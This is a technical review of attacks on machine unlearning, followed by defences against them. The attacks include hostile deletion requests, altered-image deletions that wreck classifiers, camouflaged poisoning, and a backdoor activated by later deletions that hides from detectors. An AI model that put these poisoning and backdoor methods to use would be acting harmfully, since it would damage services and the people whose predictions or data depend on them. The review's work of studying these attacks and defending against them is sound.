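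| Chen and colleagues, film reviews | 1–5% | 69–346, or about ten times as many | whole training set |

The last row depends on which version of the film-review data the researchers used. One has 6,920 full sentences, while the other also includes shorter phrases and has about 67,000 entries.

None of these budgets is low for a private individual. A stock-photo agency, a data broker or a hospital might hold thousands of records in one training set, but the right to erasure belongs to the people the records describe, not to the organisation that holds them. The examples an attacker controls would also have to include the influential ones. Of the studies here, only Liu and colleagues model this limit explicitly. They give the attacker a random portion of the data, and the attack success rates fell as that portion shrank.

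One person could make the 25 deletions in the MNIST experiment, but they wrecked the model only when the service used a fragile update. For services that retrain, the most relevant figure comes from outside the attack literature. Ilyas and colleagues changed the predictions for about half of CIFAR-10 test images by removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for each one. That is well below the CIFAR-10 budgets in the table, although finding the images took a lot of computation.

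The researchers ran all of these attacks on their own models, and no attack on a working service appears to be on public record. Such an attack would be difficult to recognise, because the operator would see only that the model had changed after a batch of lawful deletions, and would have to work out whether someone had chosen them to cause the change.

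## How much does the attacker's knowledge matter?

Published deletion attacks mostly assume an attacker who can inspect the model or train a good substitute for it. Cianfarani and Cohen studied whether an attacker benefits from seeing how the model changes after each deletion and from knowing the rest of the training set. Knowing how the service unlearns also helps, because the unlearning method determines what the attacker has to predict.

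### Adaptive and collective requesters

In Cianfarani and Cohen's model, a requester with a deletion budget of $k$ names one example in each round, and the service unlearns it and produces a new model. The request in round $t$ can depend on everything the requester has seen:

$$u^t = \mathrm{Req}\big(D, \theta^0, u^1, \theta^1, \ldots, u^{t-1}, \theta^{t-1}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $u^i$ is the $i$th deleted example and $\theta^i$ is the model after that deletion. A nonadaptive requester can study the initial model $\theta^0$ but must choose every deletion before the first one is carried out. An adaptive requester can also use the later models to choose what to delete next. For example, weeks after a chatbot's release, Alice notices that it has started to repeat her personal information and asks for it to be deleted. Bob can't do this if the developer collects all requests before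 publishing the final model, even if other people's deletions cause that model to reveal his data.

An individual requester ranks each example by a score that depends only on that example and the models seen so far. Participants in an anonymous medical study are in this position because they don't know who else took part. A collective requester can use the whole training set. The terms describe what the requester knows, so a single attacker with a copy of the training set counts as collective.

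### Deletion as a knapsack problem

Cianfarani and Cohen compare the best possible requester of each type, assuming that the service retrains from scratch and that the requester wants to raise the error rate. They use a simple learning problem in which the data consist of groups of identical examples, and each group has one correct label. The best classifier memorises the label of every group in the training set and guesses on the others. Deleting copies from a group therefore has no effect until the last one is gone, when the classifier has to guess and gets half of that group's inputs wrong.

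If group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all inputs and has $n_i$ copies in the training set, the attacker wants the set of groups $S$ that solves

$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} n_i \le k$$

This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. A collective requester knows the size $n_i$ of every group. An individual requester knows only each group's average size and how the size varies around that average, and learns the true size by deleting the copies. Even with full information, the problem is intractable in the worst case, so the results describe what an attacker with unlimited computing power could achieve.

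Knowing the data can increase the expected damage by half. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and the budget equals the average size of one. In a large dataset, each group fits within the budget about half the time, but the budget almost never covers both. A collective requester fails only when both groups are too large, and so succeeds three times in four. An individual requester has to guess which group is smaller and succeeds half the time. Success adds 25 percentage points to the error rate, so the expected increases are 3/16 and 1/8, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is the same for adaptive requesters, because abandoning a group halfway through never helps.

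Seeing the updated models also helps an individual requester. Suppose an attacker can delete ten examples. Group A has either two copies or eight, with equal probability, group B has eight, and group C has two. Removing every copy in A or B adds 20 points to the error rate, and removing every copy in C adds 10. Deleting the groups in any order fixed in advance adds 30 points on average. An attacker who deletes A first can see from the updated models how many deletions A took, then choose B if A had two copies and C if it had eight, which adds 35 points on average.

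These figures are invented and don't follow the size distribution that Cianfarani and Cohen assume. Under their distribution, a numerical search found a case where adaptivity increased the expected damage by a factor of about 1.064. The three group frequencies they print for this case add up to 1.01, so at least one is probably a misprint. Both 1.5 and 1.064 are lower bounds on the largest possible advantage, and nobody has established upper bounds in this setting.

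Requesters acting collectively gain nothing from adapting their requests as they go if the service retrains. The final model's distribution depends only on which examples were deleted, so someone who knows the whole training set can work out the best list of deletions in advance. Cianfarani and Cohen prove this for any dataset and any measure of performance.

### Shapley values

Since the best list is usually out of reach, Cianfarani and Cohen tested rankings based on the Shapley value, which measures how much each example contributes to a model's accuracy. Imagine adding the training examples in random order and retraining after each one. An example's Shapley value is the average increase in accuracy when it arrives:

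$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $h(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$.

Suppose group a makes up a third of all inputs and group b makes up the rest, and the training set contains one example from a and two identical examples from b. The first example to arrive from a group raises accuracy by half the group's share, which is 1/6 for a and 1/3 for b. The example from a is always the first from its group, so its Shapley value is 1/6. Each example from b arrives before its copy half the time, so its value is also $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

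With one deletion, the best choice is the example from a, which raises the error rate by 1/6. An attacker who breaks the tie at random raises it by only 1/18 on average, the same as deleting a random example. Cianfarani and Cohen use this case to prove that Shapley rankings aren't always optimal.

Leave-one-out retraining would find the best single deletion here, because removing one copy from b has no effect. But with two deletions, an attacker using those scores would remove the example from a and one from b, which still raises the error by only 1/6. Removing both copies from b would raise it by 1/3, and removing a random pair would raise it by 2/9 on average. The Shapley value gives duplicates credit that leave-one-out scores miss, but it doesn't account for whether the budget is large enough to delete all of them.

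### Results on images

Cianfarani and Cohen trained a ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. They approximated the network with a simpler classifier that compares each image with its ten nearest neighbours, because exact Shapley values for the network would take too much computation. The accuracies below are averages over four trials.

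| How the requester chose images | Test accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Shapley values, calculated once | 81.6% |
| Shapley values, recalculated after each batch | 62.7% |

Two other rankings, both individual, also left accuracy below 84 per cent. One started with the images with the lowest loss, on the theory that people might object when a model confidently classifies their data. The other started with the images that an attacker could most easily identify as training data. Making these rankings adaptive hardly changed the results. However, the printed formula for the adaptive loss ranking selects the highest loss, so it's unclear which order the researchers used.

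The large effect of recalculating the Shapley values is consistent with the proof that collective requesters gain nothing from adaptivity. The proof compares only the best possible lists, and a list based on one set of Shapley values can be far from the best. An attacker with the full training set could probably have made much the same list in advance by retraining their own copy of the model after each simulated batch. The result therefore shows the value of rescoring more than the value of watching the service's model.

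Cianfarani and Cohen also tested an individual Shapley ranking, calculated with the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images they hadn't used for training, but it did worse than random deletion. They attribute this to a noisy estimate, and earlier work suggests that such a ranking can beat random deletion in some settings. In this test, though, similar data was a poor substitute for the actual training set.

All these attacks deleted 36 per cent of the data to reduce overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether ten deletions could change one prediction. The results also depended on the unlearning method. When the service fine-tuned the model with random labels on the deleted images, the pattern was similar to that seen with retraining. SCRUB, which trains the new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted images, was much more resistant. Deleting 9,000 images chosen by the fixed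 Shapley ranking didn't appear to reduce the model's accuracy under SCRUB.

### What does a ranking have to predict?

An attacker's ranking only has to predict the effect of the deletion method the service uses. If the attacker knows that the service applies a particular approximate update instead of retraining, a score that predicts retraining badly may still work.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, propose an update whose effect an attacker should be able to predict with even simple gradient similarity. They start from the influence-based update and replace the part that needs the inverse Hessian, reasoning that learning a new example with the opposite gradient would cancel out the deleted one. They therefore add the deleted examples' gradients, times a learning rate, to the parameters. This is a step of gradient ascent, and for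 a small step, gradient similarity predicts its effect on any target. Liu and colleagues don't study attacks, so the conclusion about them is an inference. Their full method also corrects the update using the remaining data and limits gradient sizes during training, and an accurate prediction would have to account for both.

The best example to delete can depend on the update. In the earlier case with curvatures of 100 and 1, the example with gradient (2, 0) ranks higher by gradient similarity, so it is the better choice against gradient ascent. The example with gradient (0, 1) ranks higher by the influence function and is far better against retraining.

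### Evidence that updates and retraining differ

*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison for genuine examples. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and applied gradient ascent to each. A typical set left an error rate of 3.8 per cent on the remaining training images, but the worst left 30.9 per cent. With so few images, the update was a single step, so an attacker who knew the model could test thousands of sets without any ranking. With exact unlearning, tested on 500 random sets of each size, the choice of images made only a slight difference, which grew a little for larger sets.

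Random search is unlikely to find the rare set that flips one prediction, so this doesn't show that retrained models are safe from targeted attacks. But it does suggest that an attacker with a small budget can damage overall accuracy much more under gradient ascent than under retraining.

For some models, theory also limits what deletion can achieve under retraining. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every example's loss has a gradient no longer than $L$ and a curvature of at least $M$ in every direction, retraining moves the parameters by at most

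$$\frac{2L}{MN}\,|D_f|$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $|D_f|$ the number of deletions. With $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$ and ten deletions from 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.2, however much the attacker knows. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses aren't convex. Gradient ascent has no such general limit, because a service can keep taking steps.

Approximate updates can also cause damage that retraining would not, and an attacker may easily be able to choose which examples are harmed. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. Compared with retraining, the expected extra squared error on another example is proportional to the square of the inner product between the two inputs. When they removed the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier, the digits that the network represented most similarly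 to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

A service might try to repair this damage by training further on the remaining data. Dolgova and Stich analysed such repairs for an update that gives the deleted examples random labels. In their simplified setting, full repair restored the retrained model's predictions on the remaining training examples, but not necessarily on new inputs similar to the deleted ones. An attacker's target is usually a new input, so similarity to the target might be a useful guide to the side effects of a crude update, even though it is a poor guide to the effects of retraining. None of these experiments tested this as an attack, and repair also makes the outcome harder to predict. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that a step that improves the fit to the remaining data partly reverses the forgetting when the loss gradients on the deleted and remaining data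 point the same way. An attacker would therefore need to know something about the remaining data to predict the combined result.

The examples that matter most to a trained model may be the ones that gradient ascent is worst at unlearning. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most ascent-based runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. For a set of highly important images, no setting showed any sign of successful unlearning. The paper also shows that, in a logistic regression, combining ascent on the deleted data with descent on the rest can leave the model further from the retrained one than when it started.

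These studies support, but don't fully test, the argument that an attacker should predict the service's actual procedure. Zhao and colleagues found that forget sets chosen for one approximate update usually worked under another, but they didn't test the same sets under full retraining. The ranking of examples must also suit the attacker's goal. *Challenging Forgets* searched for the sets whose influence was hardest to erase, but retraining without those sets didn't reduce accuracy.

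The table shows what an attacker would need to know in each case. It follows from the formulas rather than from attack experiments.

| Service's method | Suitable score | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One small step of gradient ascent | Gradient similarity | The parameters and their own examples |
| Second-order update | Influence function | The parameters and the curvature, which depends on everyone's data |
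| Retraining with the same seed | Metagradient | All the data, the training procedure and the seed |
| Retraining with a new seed | Average effect over many runs | All the data and the training procedure |

In Cianfarani and Cohen's terms, an individual requester who can see the model knows enough to attack a service that uses plain gradient ascent. Attacking a service that retrains the model requires information closer to what a collective requester has.

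### When chance decides the outcome

Suppose the service retrains with a new seed, and the correct label's margin over its nearest rival averages 1.0 across training runs. The attacker's deletions lower the average by 1.2, to −0.2, and retraining varies the margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{margin} < 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$$

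where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Without the deletions, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

To have a 90 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have to lower the average margin by 1.64, which takes about 37 per cent more deletions if their effects are additive. If the attacker's estimate of 1.2 is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of success falls from 66 to 61 per cent. If the update were known and had no randomness, an attacker who had calculated a final margin of −0.2 could be sure of the flip.

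The result also depends on how long the attacker needs the change to last. If the service retrains three times with independent seeds, the prediction has a 96 per cent chance of flipping at least once, but only a 28 per cent chance of being flipped in all three models.

### Owning only part of the data

An attacker may know exactly which examples to delete, but those examples may belong to other people. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) models this situation as a game in which the attacker controls a fixed set of examples and may have some information about the rest. After each deletion, the attacker sees the updated output and chooses which of their own examples to delete next.

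How much this weakens the attack depends on how unevenly influence is spread. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, their effects on a target are additive and normally distributed around zero, and the attacker knows these effects exactly. The table shows what the attacker could achieve by deleting ten examples if they controlled a random part of the data.

| Examples the attacker controls | Average effect, relative to the best ten overall |
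|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 | about 84% |
| 500 | about 64% |
| 50 | about 36% |
| 10 | 0% |

Owning 1 per cent of the data would thus preserve almost two-thirds of the effect. But if a few examples dominate, an attacker who doesn't own them loses nearly all of it. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, for example, only the families of the four young children could have requested the most influential deletions. One person's records tend to resemble each other, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. This could help the attacker if the records resemble the target, or leave the attacker with no useful examples.

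People can reduce both problems by pooling their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) studies groups that see only their members' data but use it to estimate properties of the whole population. Such a group knows more than Cianfarani and Cohen's individual requesters, who know nothing about the other data, but less than their collective requesters, who know all of it. Members in the 2025 study change their data instead of deleting it, but a group planning deletions could also use its pooled records to estimate the curvature, which a single member can't see.

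## What changes if the attacker can alter, invent or plant the data?

An attacker who can alter data can sometimes do the same damage with fewer deletion requests than one who can only choose among genuine examples. If a service unlearns by gradient ascent and doesn't check requests against its records, requests to delete ten altered images can ruin an image classifier. Altered requests don't affect a service that retrains from its own records. An attacker can still harm a retrained model by getting altered data into the training set, either before training or through a later correction.

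### Deletion requests for altered images

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues alter the pixels of genuine training images. They repeatedly simulate the unlearning update, calculate how each pixel affects the resulting loss on the remaining data, and change the pixels to raise that loss. The labels stay the same, and the altered images look almost identical to the originals.

The side effects of an ascent step depend on the inner product of the forget set's gradient and the remaining data's gradient. With genuine images, an attacker can use only the gradients of images already in the training set. Altering the pixels lets the attacker search for a forget set whose gradient is large and points in the same direction as the remaining data's gradient.

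The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the remaining training images, in percentage points. In the last column, the attacker prepared the images using a surrogate model.

| Altered images | CIFAR-10, known model | ImageNet, known model | CIFAR-10, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 3.6 |

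In the worst cases, accuracy on test images fell to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Unlearning ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images chosen at random left accuracy on the remaining data at about 98 per cent, and even the worst set of ten unaltered images left it at 69 per cent. Combining gradient ascent with training on the remaining data didn't stop the attack.

The researchers also tested an attacker who can't see the model's parameters and knows only the loss after each trial update. The abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 for this case, but the largest drop in the results table would leave it at about 50 per cent. The method also needs the results of many trial deletions, which a real service is unlikely to provide. But the attacker doesn't need any training data. When the attack started from random pixels, ten requests lowered accuracy on the remaining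 CIFAR-10 images by 67 points.

### Why retraining is unaffected

Huang and colleagues explain the attack with a simple linear classifier. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to get the weights $h = \sum_i y_i x_i$. To unlearn an example, the service subtracts $y\,x$. For genuine examples, this gives exactly the same weights as retraining.

Now suppose the attacker submits $m$ altered examples, each shifted by a distance $\varepsilon$ along the direction of the weights:

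$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,y\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The service then ends up with

$$h' = h_{\text{retrained}} - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\|h\|}\,h$$

For example, if 10,000 inputs of length 1 are almost at right angles to one another, as random inputs with enough features are, the weights have a length of about 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 250 requests, the service subtracts an extra 1.25 times the original weights. This reverses the prediction for every remaining example from correct to wrong. Deleting the 250 originals would have left those predictions correct.

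The damage occurs because the update subtracts something that training never added. The update is exact for genuine deletions, so neither lost data nor a poor approximation explains the damage. A service that retrains instead starts from its stored training set, so if an altered image matches nothing there, the service has nothing to leave out. If the service matches the altered image to its original, it removes the original, and the attacker can only choose which genuine examples to delete.

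### Corrections instead of deletions

Retraining gives less protection if users can ask a service to correct their data. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, study an attacker who asks for this on the pretext of removing noise or private details. The first-order update then replaces the original examples' gradients with those of the altered copies:

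$$\theta' = \theta + \tau\Big(\sum_p \nabla\ell(z_p) - \sum_p \nabla\ell(\tilde z_p)\Big)$$

Here $z_p$ is an original example, $\tilde z_p$ its altered copy and $\tau$ the unlearning rate. The researchers picked training images at random and changed each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3 per cent of its range. They adjusted these changes until the updated model classified chosen bird pictures as dogs.

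With 6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack succeeded in about 76 per cent of attempts against the first-order update and 87 per cent against amnesiac unlearning. Against SISA with five shards, the attack targeted three, just enough to win the vote. It succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts with 6 per cent of the images altered and 97.5 per cent with 10 per cent altered. SISA retrains the affected models, but their training data now includes the altered copies, so retraining on them puts the attack into effect. Random noise of the same size worked poorly in place of the attack's alterations.

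Being able to alter images didn't clearly reduce the number of deletion requests. Six per cent of CIFAR-10 is 3,000 images, while Zhao and colleagues deleted between 500 and 2,500 genuine ones. The main benefit was that the attacker didn't have to choose particular images, because the attack worked with randomly selected ones. In a smaller test on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, altering 72 examples gave a success rate of 65 per cent under the first-order update.

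### Influence scores in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates. In *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) imagine banks that train a credit-rating model this way. One bank wants the model to give another bank's customer a low rating.

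The attacker uses Koh and Liang's influence scores to find the examples in its own data that most support the correct prediction for the target. It keeps high-ranking examples that share a label, shifts their features towards the target's, and submits the shifted versions for unlearning.

Chen and colleagues write that deleting the influential examples without altering them is ineffective, mainly because the shared model combines what it learns from many clients. Suppose a deletion would lower the target's score by 0.10 in the attacker's own copy of the model. If the server averages 20 equal clients, the score in the shared model falls by only about 0.005, and the other clients' data still support the original prediction.

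The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The closest evidence is their comparison with Zhao and colleagues' attack, which deletes genuine examples without altering them. Its success rate was close to zero on MNIST and no more than about 20 per cent on CIFAR-10 in most tests. Shifting randomly chosen examples also did much worse than the full attack, so both the ranking and the alteration seem to matter.

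With two malicious clients and a request rate of 0.3 per cent, the full attack succeeded on average in 89 per cent of attempts when the clients held similar data, 68 per cent when their data differed, and 55 per cent on real credit records. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If the rate refers to each client's own data, as the paper's definition suggests, an attacker with a twentieth of CIFAR-10 would alter only seven or eight images.

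The alterations were large, however. In the main tests, each example could be moved the full distance to the target, making it a copy. When the researchers allowed only 60 per cent of that distance, success rates under one of the two unlearning methods fell to between 60 and 80 per cent. They also describe the altered examples as close to the target but with a different label, which makes the attack resemble data poisoning more than deletion.

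### Planting data and deleting its camouflage

In camouflaged poisoning, which Di and colleagues proposed in 2022, the attacker plants a poison set $P$ and a camouflage set $K$ alongside the clean data $C$. As Chen and colleagues describe it, deleting $K$ activates the poison:

$$C \cup P \cup K \;\longrightarrow\; C \cup P$$

Exact unlearning produces the same model as training on $C \cup P$, as in an ordinary poisoning attack. The camouflage only helps the attacker get past the checks that a developer runs after training. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both sets without access to the developer's model. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) plants benign but unusually informative samples, and every passive poisoning detector it tested on CIFAR-10 missed them.

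*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) plants a backdoor and then activates it by deleting clean images. The attacker adds a nearly invisible pattern to images from the target class, which they want the model to predict, and from other classes, without changing any labels. The conflicting labels keep the link between the pattern and the target class weak. Deleting clean images from the other classes is meant to remove the pattern's link to those classes.

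The researchers altered about 5 per cent of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the pattern made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 28.3 per cent of the time before unlearning and between 78.2 and 92.7 per cent afterwards, depending on which of five approximate unlearning methods they used. In a similar test, the earlier backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues reached 45 per cent.

They didn't test retraining, which might not activate this backdoor because the altered images with other labels would still be in the training set and the conflict would remain. A backdoor also didn't require deletion. When the researchers chose the images to alter at random, the pattern worked 86 per cent of the time before any unlearning. Careful selection and later deletion mainly kept the backdoor hidden during training.

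### Making deletion expensive

An attacker can also use planted data to waste a service's computing power. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attack the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues. The service keeps an upper bound $\beta$ on the accumulated error of its approximate updates and retrains from scratch when the method's random noise can no longer hide it. Each deletion raises the bound by

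$$\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

where $X$ contains the remaining inputs, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature can change, and $\Delta\theta$ is the influence estimate of how far the parameters move. If an example's influence doubles, its deletion uses up the allowance four times as fast. The attacker therefore alters examples before training to make their influence as large as possible, then asks the service to delete them.

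In a test on two MNIST digits, the service could normally process about 132 deletions before retraining. With altered examples, it could handle only about 8, so 500 requests would trigger about 61 retrainings instead of four. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67 to 94 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker prepared the examples with similar data instead of the service's own.

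Curvature mattered here too, and ignoring it weakened the attack. When Marchant and colleagues maximised only the size of the gradient, the service could process about 16 deletions between retrainings, twice as many as when they maximised the full influence estimate. They didn't test whether an attacker could get a similar result by choosing genuine examples that already have a large influence.

### Exposing other people's data

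Deleting genuine data can also harm people's privacy, even if the service retrains perfectly. Suppose a service publishes the median of a set of salaries, using the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The salaries are 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, so it publishes 40,000. Alice, who earns 60,000, deletes her record. The service now publishes 30,000, which is someone else's salary. Alice couldn't have learned it from the first release.

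*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that a few deletions can expose almost an entire dataset. The proof uses an artificial task in which each release answers one batch of counting questions about the data, selected by the number of specially marked records. A single release can be differentially private, meaning that any one person's record only slightly changes the probability of any output. But an attacker who owns the marked records can delete them one at a time and use the answers from all the batches to reconstruct the other records.

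The attacker needs about $3kn/t$ marked records, where $n$ is proportional to the size of the dataset, $t$ is the number of questions per batch and $k$ allows for noise in the count of marked records. Since $t$ can grow almost as fast as $n$, the number of marked records needed can grow very slowly as the dataset grows. The result is purely theoretical and requires the attacker to see the output after every deletion, so it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak data this way.

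The paper instead proposes that anyone who knows the first output and the deleted values should be able to simulate all later outputs. A published sum meets this requirement because the new total is the old total minus the deleted value, but the exact median doesn't.

### Comparing the attacks

The budgets in the table aren't directly comparable. For planted data, the budget includes only the later deletions, not the work of contributing the data before training.

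| Attack | Attacker's freedom | Budget | Unlearning method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Submit altered or invented images | 10–100 requests | Gradient ascent | Test accuracy as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet |
| Qian and colleagues | Replace training images with altered copies | 6% of training images | First-order update | About 76% success |
| Qian and colleagues | Same | 10% of training images | SISA | 97.5% success |
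| Chen and colleagues | Rank own data by influence, then alter it | 0.3% request rate, two clients | Two federated methods | 89% average success with similar client data |
| Di and colleagues | Plant poison and camouflage | All planted camouflage | Exact or approximate | Deletion activates the poison |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Plant a hidden pattern, then delete clean images | About 5% of training data altered | Five approximate methods | Trigger success on CIFAR-10 rises from 28.3% to 78.2–92.7% |
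| Marchant and colleagues | Plant altered examples, then delete them | Up to 500 requests in the long-run test | Certified removal | 67–94% fewer deletions between retrainings |
| *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* | Delete own records and see every output | A slowly growing number of records | Perfect retraining | Reconstruction of almost all other records in an artificial task |

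## What protects a model against hostile deletion requests?

A service can check each deletion request before acting on it, or it can train the model so that no small set of deletions changes it much. Checks can stop requests that use altered or invented data, but requests to delete genuine examples pass. The service has to guard against those through the way it trains the model, and the methods that offer guarantees either reduce accuracy or apply only to simple models.

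### Checking requests against the records

The strictest check is an exact fingerprint, which rejects an image if even one pixel differs from the stored version. It would reject requests from honest users who kept only a compressed copy of their photo. Huang and colleagues tested six more tolerant checks, which reject a submitted image if its distance from the stored images exceeds a threshold. Four of them use image hashes, short codes that change little when the image changes little. A fifth, LPIPS, compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, and the sixth compares the pixels directly. The hashes and LPIPS are meant for services that can't keep full copies of their training data.

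The researchers used 100 CIFAR images and simulated honest users by saving copies as compressed JPEGs. For each check, they estimated how often it measured an attacker's image as farther from the original than an honest copy. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the attacker altered the images freely, most checks scored above 70 per cent. When the attacker kept the alterations small, the scores often fell well below 50 per cent because the attacker's images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies. LPIPS went from one of the best checks to the worst. A threshold strict enough to stop these images would therefore turn away many honest users. Keeping the alterations small weakened the attack only slightly.

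A service that still has its training data can avoid this trade-off. Huang and colleagues suggest using the submitted image only as a search query, then unlearning the closest stored image instead, so the altered pixels never reach the update. Letting users select a record from their own account would have the same effect and also prevent them from deleting other people's data. But neither measure stops an attacker from choosing genuine examples whose deletion harms the model.

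### What the law allows a service to refuse

Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, an organisation may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. The organisation has to prove this. Hundreds of requests from one person who only wants to force a service to keep retraining might meet this description. Requests from ten past borrowers who each ask once for the erasure of their own loan file probably wouldn't, even if the borrowers had coordinated. A service would rarely have evidence of such coordination.

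The service must meet any valid request. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for legal claims, but harm to a model's accuracy isn't one of them.

The law normally gives a service a month to respond, so the service could collect deletion requests and process them in one batch. Requesters then couldn't watch the model change between deletions. In Cianfarani and Cohen's analysis, however, if the service retrains, requesters who know the whole training set gain no advantage from watching. Batching would therefore do little against them.

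### A limit on how far the parameters can move

If a model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, there is a limit to how far an attacker's deletions can move its parameters. Zhao and colleagues prove that retraining without $|F|$ of the $N$ examples moves the parameters by at most $2L|F|/(MN)$, whichever examples the attacker chooses. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest gradient norm that any one example can have, and the convexity constant $M$ is the smallest curvature of any example's loss.

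The bound holds because the gradients of all $N$ examples sum to zero at the trained parameters. After $|F|$ examples are deleted, the remaining gradients sum to a vector of norm at most $L|F|$. The remaining $N - |F|$ examples have a total curvature of at least $M(N-|F|)$, so their gradients sum to zero again within a distance of $L|F|/\big(M(N-|F|)\big)$. If the attacker deletes at most half of the data, this distance is within the stated bound.

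With $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$ and 50 deletions from 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.02. Suppose a logistic regression gives a loan applicant a score of 0.52, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 0.08. If her input vector has length 1, the sum can fall by at most 0.02, to 0.06. Her score would then be 0.515, so no choice of 50 deletions can cause her to be rejected. But with 10 deletions from only 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.2, and the bound no longer rules out a rejection.

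In logistic regression, the data alone guarantee almost no curvature, so $M$ comes mainly from the penalty on large weights. If $M$ is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit for 50 deletions from 50,000 rises from 0.02 to 2, which is useless for most purposes. A stronger penalty tightens the limit, but it pushes the weights towards zero and eventually makes the model fit the data poorly. The two constants can both hold only within a bounded range of parameters, because a loss with curvature of at least $M$ everywhere keeps getting steeper without limit.

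The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks because their losses curve downwards in some directions, so no positive $M$ exists. A slight change in the data can also make training converge to a different minimum, far from the original.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits the effect of each example, but it doesn't require a convex loss. A training procedure has this property if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. Applying the limit once for each deleted example gives

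$$P_k \le e^{k\epsilon}\,P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that the model gets the target input wrong when trained on all the data, and $P_k$ is the same probability after $k$ deletions.

Suppose $P_0$ is 2 per cent and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. After ten deletions, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most 5.4 per cent, whichever examples the attacker chose. After 50 deletions, the formula multiplies $P_0$ by 148, which gives a useless limit of more than 100 per cent. To keep the probability below 3.4 per cent after 50 deletions, the service would need $\epsilon = 0.01$.

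Developers can train deep networks with differential privacy by capping each example's gradient and adding noise at every step, but Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy even when $\epsilon$ is large. A large $\epsilon$ also offers little protection against deletions. At $\epsilon = 8$, deleting a single example could in principle multiply the probability of a wrong prediction by almost 3,000.

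Guo and colleagues also point out that a differentially private model doesn't need updating after a deletion, because it is already hard to distinguish from a model trained without the deleted example. If the service leaves the model unchanged, hostile requests have no effect on it. However, a regulator might not accept this as erasure, and the guarantee weakens as deletions add up.

Some unlearning guarantees assume a fixed list of deletion requests. Cianfarani and Cohen report that Gupta and colleagues used differential privacy to extend such guarantees to cases where people choose their requests in response to updated models. The extended guarantees cover only the removal of the deleted data, not the effect of deletion on anyone else's predictions.

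### Voting over separate shards

Training separate models on separate shards, as SISA does, gives a guarantee that needs neither convexity nor noise. Each deletion changes at most one vote, which at worst switches from the winning label to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe against $k$ deletions if

$$n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{runner-up}} > 2k$$

where $n$ counts the votes for each label. For example, if 31 models vote for one label and 12 for the other, the lead is 19, and nine deletions can't overturn it. In the worst case, they reduce the result to 22–21. A tenth deletion could reverse it.

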